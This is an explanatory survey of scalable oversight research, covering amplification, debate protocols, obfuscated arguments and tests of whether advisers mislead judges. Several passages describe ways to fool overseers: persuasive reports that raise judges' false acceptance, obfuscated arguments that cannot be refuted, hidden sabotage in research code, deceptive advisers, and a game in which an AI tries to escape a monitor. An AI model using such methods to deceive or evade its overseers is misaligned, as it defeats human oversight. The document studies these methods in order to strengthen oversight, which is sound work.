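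## How do errors enter when a judge relies on answers to sub-questions?

In amplification, the judge splits a question into sub-questions, a model answers them, and the judge combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues train the model by repeating this with many questions. A second model learns to imitate the judge, so that most rounds can run without a person. The first model learns to give the same final answers without using sub-questions.

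The model starts by answering at random, so at first the judge gets right only what it could have answered alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the judge can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns too. This continues as long as the judge and several copies of the model do even a little better together than one copy does alone.

Because the model learns by imitation, it gets no reward for persuading the judge. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead base a reward on the judge's answers, which would bring back the risk of judge hacking. Even with imitation, if a wrong sub-answer leads the judge to a wrong final answer, the model learns that answer and may pass it on in later rounds.

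### What did the first experiments test?

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small mathematical tasks with known answers, such as finding the distance between two of 64 points in a network. A hand-written algorithm replaced the human judge. It split each question by a fixed rule and automatically received the correct answer whenever it asked for a basic fact, such as whether one point led directly to another. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as when it was trained on the correct answers. Training with amplification consulted the algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas training on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

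The experiments showed that a model can learn from answers built on its own earlier answers without its output turning into nonsense. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions. The algorithm used in place of a person also made none of the mistakes people make when they get tired, forget a consideration or misread an answer, so nearly all the errors had to come from the model's sub-answers.

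Errors in the answers to sub-questions spread to the final answer. In one task, the model had to say where an item would end up after as many as 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. For 63 repetitions, the algorithm split the question into where the item would be after 31 and where another 31 would move it from there, then looked up the last step. If the first answer is wrong, the final answer is wrong even when every later step is right. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting.

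On the network task, the algorithm could check some answers. When the model named the first point on the way to the destination, the algorithm tested whether that point was directly connected to the start. This check could detect an impossible route but not an unnecessarily long one.

### Where does the judge have to trust?

Christiano and colleagues also describe an untested example in which a judge compares two designs for a city's public transport. The judge asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. To compare usefulness, someone has to forecast how many people would travel on each design. That forecast depends on how many people travel now, corrected for faulty counts, and on how that number will change.

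An error can enter when the question is first split into sub-questions. Suppose a judge is choosing between designs, and neither the judge nor the model asks whether the tunnels in one of them would flood. The judge could then receive a correct answer to every sub-question and still choose the wrong design. Asking the model what else could go wrong may help, but the judge can't tell whether the model's list is complete.

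The judge also has to trust most of the sub-answers. It could look up the current passenger count, but it probably can't check the forecast. By the later rounds of training, the model has learned to answer the forecasting question directly, so it has no tree of smaller answers to show. The judge could ask about the parts of the forecast separately, but it would then have to trust those answers.

When the judge combines the answers, it may misunderstand how they fit together. One answer might count passengers and another journeys, or the same expected fares might appear as a benefit in one answer and a reduction in cost in another. The judge must also decide how much a cheaper design is worth if it serves fewer people. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn such value judgments from the judge, so it would also learn the judge's mistakes in making them.

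Splitting a question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that they may not be in AI safety research, where a sub-question may itself require difficult judgment. For example, a person assessing whether a model is scheming may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is.

### How do small errors add up?

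If each of *n* sub-answers is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then

probability that at least one is wrong = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a judge relies on 50 sub-answers that are each wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. For that chance to fall to 5 per cent, each sub-answer could be wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

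How much one error matters depends on how the judge combines the answers. A wrong estimate of one small cost may barely change the total for a transport system. But suppose the employee reviewing the delivery company's route program asks the model whether each of 50 parts works, and approves the program only if every answer is yes. If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the employee will approve a correct program only 36 per cent of the time. The employee will approve a program with one faulty part about 0.7 per cent of the time, because the model has to miss the fault and also answer correctly about the other 49 parts.

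Requiring every part to pass therefore means that the judge rarely approves a faulty program but often rejects a correct one. The protection against faulty programs depends on how the task is split into questions. If none of the 50 questions covers the fault, the judge approves the faulty program as often as a correct one.

The reviewer can reduce the errors by checking each answer or by asking several copies of the model and taking a majority vote. The table compares these options. It assumes that the check never rejects a right answer and that the reviewer corrects every error the check finds.

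| How the reviewer gets each sub-answer | Error per sub-answer | Chance that at least one of 50 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2% | 64% |
| One answer, with a check that finds 90% of errors | 0.2% | 10% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.12% | 6% |
| Majority of three, a quarter of errors shared | 0.57% | 25% |

In the last row, all the copies make the same mistake on 0.5 per cent of the sub-questions, and each copy also errs independently on about 1.5 per cent of the rest. Adding more copies to the vote can remove almost all the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Even with a thousand copies, there would be a 22 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 answers is wrong.

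### How often do models share their errors?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority answer of 100 people. If *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then

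effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Batra and colleagues used the three-model version of this formula to study discussion. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so they counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. Kohli had deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall.

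Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

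Each experiment used models that differed from one another. In amplification, the copies are normally the same model, so they probably share even more of their errors. A check that uses another kind of evidence, such as running the program or finding a quotation, is less likely to repeat the model's mistake.

Errors can also be correlated across sub-questions. If a model overestimates how fast a city will grow, its forecasts of passengers, crowding and fares may all be too high. Because such errors tend to occur together, the chance that at least one of 50 answers is wrong is lower than the 64 per cent for independent errors. But the errors no longer cancel out when the judge combines the answers, and the judge has less reason to suspect a problem because the answers agree with one another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the same problem for safety assessments that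 rest on several related pieces of research by AI.

### People judging one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each person sees only one part of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. Another expert could add quotations to undermine any step.

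Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true, given the evidence for it. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

This method accepted one of 25 false claims and 10 of 24 true ones, for an accuracy of 69 per cent. When judges saw the main claim without an argument, accuracy was 55 per cent. Many false rejections are expected when every step must pass, because one wrongly failed step is enough to reject a true claim. But they also reflect Ought's choice of passing mark, which the researchers made after seeing the judgments, with the aim of limiting false acceptances. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 per cent. The passing mark made a large difference because the judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

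Ought then examined the mistakes under a less strict setting, which produced nine false acceptances and 12 false rejections. They came from all three places where amplification requires trust:

- The people who built the arguments sometimes divided them badly. Their mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 false rejections, for example when a smaller claim was more specific than it needed to be.
- Judges misread evidence without its context. One review called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim that they were high-school students. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review and did not fit into a short quotation.
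- Judges accepted conclusions that did not follow. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The reviewer was glad that the film had spread, but because of its artistic approach to history. Judges did not notice that this link was missing, and the opposing expert could not explain it using quotations alone.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind. A judge who sees one step can assess the evidence shown more easily than notice what is missing. Ought suggested letting opponents write explanations and using larger trees with simpler steps, but larger trees would also give judges more chances to make a mistake. The experiment was too small to show whether two layers of argument worked better than one.

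### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to whole novels. An algorithm cut each book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two, without having to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

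These people judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, so a summary could repeat an error from a section summary one level below and still get full marks. Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books scored lower than those at any individual step, and attributed this to errors accumulating across the steps.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only part of it and mistakenly wrote that he had proposed marriage. Important themes could also disappear without anyone making an obvious mistake. If affection between two characters builds through many small details, each detail may be too minor for a section summary, so the final summary omits the affection entirely.

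For the final test, people read 40 newly published books and rated the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored six, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. The tree made some errors easier to find because a reader who doubted a fact could trace it to the passage it came from, but this would not have helped with a theme that was missing from the summary.

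### Dividing the work among model judges

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test decomposition, and those described below each test only part of the procedure. Debate has received more attention. In its 2025 research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind said its work on amplified oversight would focus on debate.

*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) reports the largest recent test. The researchers asked models to assess work against long checklists and compared the models' verdicts with experts' verdicts. In *sharding*, several copies of the judge each see the whole piece of work but handle only some of the checklist. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

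Claude Opus 4.8 judged one attempt to reproduce a research result against a checklist of 116 items. It scored 0.60 when it assessed all the items at once and 0.79 when the researchers divided the list among copies of it. Giving the single judge as much computation as all the copies together did not improve its score, so the problem seems to have been the number of verdicts it had to give at once. Very small groups were not always better. In one comparison, judging in groups of 32 items scored 0.86, while judging one item at a time scored 0.73.

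Dividing the list, or sharding, also made the judge harder to mislead. The researchers had a model write eight reports, each claiming that the work met every requirement, and kept the one that most increased the judge's approval. On one submission, that report raised the false acceptance rate from 8 to 30 per cent for a judge with the whole list, but the rate stayed at about 4 per cent for judges with short lists. Sharding was less effective in a test on legal documents, where a misleading memo argued each point separately. The memo raised the false acceptance rate from 33 to 51 per cent, sharding reduced it to 40 per cent, and adding an opponent who argued against each point reduced it to 16 per cent.

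In these tests, the judge did not have to work out what to ask, because the checklist already existed. Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting individual checklist items into smaller checks, which is closer to amplification. This helped on one dataset whose items divided naturally into parts, but it reduced agreement with the experts in most other comparisons. Dividing a long list may therefore work mainly because the judge has less to handle at once, which doesn't show that splitting a difficult judgment makes it easier.

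Even a judge that gets the parts right may combine them badly. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave judge models claims with conflicting evidence. The correct verdict was that the evidence conflicted, but the judges often picked a side. The researchers then had each judge list the evidence for and against a claim, and gave it the list when it decided. The four judges corrected only 42 to 55 per cent of these mistakes. In one comparison, the list removed 17 cases in which a judge wrongly picked a side but added 11 in which a judge wrongly reported a conflict.

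*FormalJudge* (2026) uses a solver, a program that applies logical rules exactly, to combine facts into a verdict instead of leaving that step to a language model. A model first extracts the basic facts from a record of another model's actions, and the solver then works out the verdict. This way, a judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by models with 72 billion much better than the best judge that relied on a language model's own reasoning. The solver makes no logical errors in combining the facts, but the verdict can still be wrong if the model extracts a fact incorrectly or the rules leave something out.

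### Searching research code for sabotage

In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues compared debate with splitting on a task where a missed fault could be deliberate. Their paper, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, uses Auditing Sabotage Bench, a test made up of nine machine-learning research codebases and altered versions of them. The judge has to identify the sabotaged versions. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases*, which introduced the test, found that neither leading models nor people helped by a model could do this reliably.

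The results are *AUROC* scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC that Wang used to compare judges. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. The best model in the original test scored 0.77.

Yudelson and colleagues found that debate gave little or no benefit over a judge working alone. They then had many agents search in parallel, each for one specific kind of sabotage. This raised the AUROC by about 0.09, which means the judge would rank about nine more of every hundred pairs correctly. The gain could be due to chance, and the project is still under way.

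The gain is plausible, because an agent that looks for one problem, such as test data leaking into the training set, has a much easier task than one that looks for any possible problem. But the search depends on somebody having thought of the right kind of sabotage, and a saboteur who knew which kinds were being checked could choose another.

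## Can a wrong argument be made too hard to refute?

Splitting a question into parts exposes a wrong answer only if someone can find the wrong part. In debate, that is the opponent's job. The original theory of debate assumed the opponent could always do this, and much of the later work is about what happens when the opponent can't.

### What could a judge decide with perfect debaters?

Irving and colleagues approached this through complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Without help, this judge can decide only problems that can be solved in polynomial time. If a model shows it a solution, it can also decide problems whose solutions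 are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku.

Debate lets the judge decide much harder problems. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide any problem in *PSPACE*. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which player would win a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

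In the proof, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". If *q* is the question, *H* is the judge and each *x* is a statement, the answer is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts her answer. It is a standard theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form. So Alice can always win when the true answer is "yes", and Bob can when it is "no".

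Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. There are about 10³⁰ whole numbers in that range, too many to test one at a time. In a debate, Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and how many are in the lower half, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to that half, and Alice splits it again. After 100 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

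The judge only has to do simple arithmetic and one test, but Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted. Finding that out could take about as much computing as answering the original question. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake, but real judges make systematic errors that a debater could exploit. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, and do not expect any trainable model to solve every problem in PSPACE.

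### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules for model debaters, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has since moved on to, so it cannot adapt its answers to that part.

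None of the rule changes stopped *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a wrong answer that contain a few false steps, though neither debater knows which steps are false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test showed that it was not prime, but nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one could also find the factors. If the honest debater objects that the argument must have a mistake somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

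Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors. If nobody found a mistake, the judge would have good reason to trust the proof. But in the physics debates, they could not find any such feature that separated the dishonest arguments from honest ones.

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where it fails. They look for a claim that is probably true if their answer is right, but only about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then repeat this with more claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten are all true is only about 0.1 per cent. The argument will almost certainly rest on a false claim, which makes a false conclusion easy to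 support. Questioning the debater would not reveal the flaw, because the debater doesn't know where it is.

Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 steps all being true, and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, finding that all ten steps are true should raise the probability that it is sound from 50 to only 50.25 per cent.

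Being more cautious does not help, because honest arguments look much the same. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, but the judge can be only 99.9 per cent sure of each. If errors are independent, the judge's confidence in the whole argument should be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

A judge who accepts arguments of this kind will accept obfuscated ones, and a judge who rejects them will also reject sound ones.

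Barnes and Christiano ran into the same difficulty when they wrote out honest arguments about physics. They already had about 30 claims when each argument was less than half complete, and the two sides' probabilities for any of the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

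Random checks work much better on an argument whose conclusion still holds when a few steps are false. If the conclusion is wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, ten checks have about a 65 per cent chance of finding a false step, and 30 checks have about a 96 per cent chance. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is robust in this way or small enough to search for a single flaw. They believe that many important decisions are not supported by either kind of argument. An expert can have good reason, from long experience, to be 90 per cent confident in an answer and still be unable to justify it in steps that a layperson can check.

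### Writing out every step

The 1,000-step argument would do no harm if the honest debater could check all 1,000 steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras relied on this in 2023 when they proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, named for limiting the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Alice writes her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob looks for a false step, and the judge checks only the step he points to. Alice wins if that step is correct; otherwise Bob wins.

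Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that an honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of computing, but only after extensive preparation. To defend the delivery company's route program, for example, Alice would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

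*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's own reasoning can be short even when a version that people can judge is too long for the model to write. If the length of the human version were the square of the model's, for example, a million steps of reasoning would become a trillion.

When Alice can write everything out, the judge has to read surprisingly little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. In one of their protocols, Alice records the result of every simple logical operation in a computation. Bob either accepts them all or gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads the position, the result that Alice recorded there and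 the two inputs to that operation. If the computation has *s* operations, then

bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The judge needs about 13 bits for a computation with 1,000 operations and 33 for one with a billion. The researchers prove that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol can make that number grow more slowly.

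These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong operation. They suggest that the judge's reading time need not limit debate, but they don't help when Bob can't find the flaw. Reading a bit is also much easier than judging a step in an ordinary argument, such as whether a forecast of passenger numbers uses the right data.

Other researchers tried to make answers easier to check without using a second debater. In 2021, Anil and colleagues proposed *prover-verifier games*, in which a model learns to write solutions that another model can check. Kirchner and colleagues applied these games to language models in 2024, aiming to make the models' outputs easier to follow.

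### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

The 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, *prover-estimator debate*, goes back to splitting the argument into parts, so that Alice doesn't have to write it all out. Each round has three moves:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that sub-claim.

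This continues until they reach a sub-claim simple enough for the judge to decide. The game is zero-sum, so any reward for Alice is an equal loss for Bob. Alice gains by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and Bob wins if she can't.

Bob can therefore challenge the argument without finding the flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, he could say that each of the dishonest debater's two claims has a 50 per cent chance of being true, which is too low to support her conclusion. To defend it, she has to say which probability should be higher, and she can't do this reliably without knowing something about the factors. Not knowing where the flaw lies protected her in ordinary debate, but here it makes her argument harder to defend.

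The researchers prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. Their proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. The construction works only if Alice's strategy is already fixed, so every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may differ for each strategy.

An honest prover can always win if she knows the answers to her sub-claims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not greatly affect whether the main claim is true. The 1,000-step argument is unstable. If exactly one step is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. That is only a tenth of a percentage point lower than in a sound argument, but the argument as a whole is certain to fail.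 (The earlier figure of 37 per cent assumed that errors were independent.)

An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover whether or not the argument is stable. An estimator can defeat any unstable argument, even a correct one, by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its sub-claims. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments, which leads to false rejections instead of false acceptances. The prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, and training should encourage it to look for one because unstable arguments lose. However, the guarantee is an average over many questions, so the prover could still win with wrong answers to a few of them.

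The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error, and the corrected version from July 2026 uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

### Choosing what to check at random

Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each one is true. Bob can object that it would take too few errors to overturn her conclusion, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one until they reach something the judge can decide.

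Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a topic support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26 per cent chance of picking one of those 17. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, she might be wrong about just one of them, and Bob's chance of picking it would be only 2 per cent.

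Li and colleagues measure this fragility with *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example with 66 papers, Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. It is 50 in the example with 50 papers, and 1,000 for an argument in which all 1,000 steps must be true.

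If Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's claim is false. If the debate goes through *d* levels of sub-claims, then

chance of catching a wrong answer in one run ≥ 1 / ρᵈ

When ρ is 4 and there are five levels, this chance is about 1 in 1,000, so roughly 3,000 runs would be enough to catch a wrong answer 95 per cent of the time. If Alice split every claim into 99 parts, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

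Bob has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, but he doesn't have to know which of them are true. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate.

However, the proof treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. If a real judge wrongly rejected one in every 1,000 true claims, an honest Alice would lose about three of the 3,000 runs, so a single loss would no longer prove that her answer was wrong. The judge would need more runs and a way to tell its own mistakes from a rare false sub-claim.

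Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments to find a flaw reliably. The result that a judge needs to read only a few dozen bits still holds, because it assumes an all-powerful Bob who already knows where the flaw is. But new rules alone can't make fragile arguments easy to check. Some classical proof systems get around similar limits by examining the inner workings of the algorithm that makes the judgments, but nobody can do that with a human judge.

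A second debater may not be necessary if the argument is robust enough. Li and colleagues describe a method that Chen, Kalai and Xi published in July 2026, in which a single model proves its answer to the judge. One version works when the computation would still give the same result if a small fraction of the human judgments it relies on were wrong.

### Would these protocols work with real and much stronger models?

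The theorems describe what the best strategies can achieve, but training may not find those strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate by training two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about QuALITY stories. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. Larger models decided the final sub-claims.

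Training did not lead to truthful reasoning. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, and argue that model size was not the only cause. An experiment with such a small model is weak evidence for that, especially since the untrained estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

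There is also little evidence about how often obfuscated arguments would arise between capable models. Irving thinks experiments since the original proposal have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and hopes researchers will build datasets designed to provoke it. The reading tests, for instance, mostly depend on a passage that a good debater can find and quote. The question matters for deployment because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton and colleagues, 2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions its safety case depends on.

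In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. According to gustaf's (2026) record in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected current human institutions, or anything close to them, to be unable to achieve "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

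The formal results offer some support for pessimism. A much stronger model may be able to answer many questions correctly even when no stable argument for the answer exists in terms people can judge, and Li and colleagues' lower bound rules out an efficient way of checking the fragile arguments that remain.

On the other hand, an honest estimator needs only about as much computing as the prover it faces. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken just because both models become far more capable than the judge. It also doesn't require people to understand everything the model knows, since the protocol rejects an answer when the model can't find a stable argument for it. This improves on ordinary debate, in which an obfuscated argument could win. How much it helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. If few do, the protocol will reject most correct answers, and developers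 will have a strong incentive to use a less cautious protocol.

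## How can a protocol be tested for misleading its judge?

A developer can't work out from theory how often a particular judge will accept wrong answers, so someone has to measure it. A sound test involves several choices, each ruling out a different way for a bad protocol to look good.

### Setting up the test

As in sandwiching, the experimenter first needs tasks with known answers. The experimenter must then show that the judge is weaker on these tasks, since otherwise it may know the answers itself. Carro and colleagues chose weaker judges by their general benchmark rankings, but the commercial models among them were already right about 85 per cent of the time or more. Elasky and colleagues had both models attempt the tasks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles and its judge only 12.5 per cent. The gap was much smaller for the larger Qwen pair, which solved 74 and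 65 per cent of the coding problems.

The adviser also needs a reason to mislead, because success with a cooperative model is weak evidence about a hostile one. Experimenters can assign it wrong answers, tell it to deceive, or reward it for the judge's approval. Telling it to deceive is the weakest of these methods if the model deceives badly. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team told a proposer to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed this by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Critics told to mislead the judge often missed blatant errors at first. The team did not study models that had learned to mislead during training, leaving that for future work.

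Two baselines, direct answering and pure deference, show whether the arguments contributed anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90 per cent of a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge who always agreed with it would be right equally often. Open consultancy, which several protocols have failed to beat, is a useful third baseline. Experimenters also need to report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because overall accuracy can hide false acceptances.

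Finally, the experimenter increases the pressure to persuade, either by choosing the best of more and more drafts or by training the model, and measures the error rates at each stage. How fast the error rates change may matter more than where they start. In the DeepMind experiments, a weakened judge that read a rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the normal judge that read one critique, but the two MCCs fell at a similar rate, and the proposers ended up almost equally accurate.

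The test is also worth repeating with other judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. Among Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the only robust improvement between successive sizes was from 1.7 to 4 billion. Stronger judges were less influenced by an answer's position and length, but still showed both biases. Carro and colleagues guarded against position bias by presenting every debate in both orders.

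### Does honesty earn the adviser more than lying?

Sudhir and colleagues, whose paper also appeared as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for training. What matters is whether the model would earn more by arguing for the truth. They run each question twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. If *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and *p*(false) is the probability it gives the false answer in the second, then

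agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

The two probabilities come from different runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. A positive score means that a model does better by being honest than by lying.

The invented example below shows how this score can conflict with accuracy. In it, each judge chooses each answer with the probability it states for that answer.

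| | Judge who always agrees | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| p(true) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| p(false) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy if the model is honest 90% of the time | 90% | 79% |
| Accuracy if the model is honest 50% of the time | 50% | 75% |
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.98 |

The judge who always agrees with the model is more accurate as long as the model is mostly honest. But training on that judge's verdicts would reward lies as much as the truth, so the training would not keep the model honest.

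In a debate where two copies of a model speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so the score contains the same information as the judge's confidence in the right answer. The score is more useful for protocols with one adviser.

The score can still be misleading unless it is read alongside the error rates. A judge who accepts 10 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones would score 1.61, well above the judge who checks, despite rejecting nearly everything.

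Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as advisers. To avoid infinite values, they used a version based on Brier scores, which simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)] and ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Average score |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No adviser | 1.24 |
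| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave honesty the largest advantage, though not by much, since the judge could already answer most of these questions. Sudhir and colleagues think consultancy scored low because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants were also told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The instructions for a single argument did not include this, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the instructions.

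These averages could hide a few questions on which lying is the better strategy. Sudhir and colleagues suggest also examining the lowest scores, because a single successful deception could cause a disaster.

### What happens as the gap grows?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how oversight would fare as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. The researchers had models play both roles in four games:

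- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful behaviour in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

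In each game, every model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the model being overseen. The researchers compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies.

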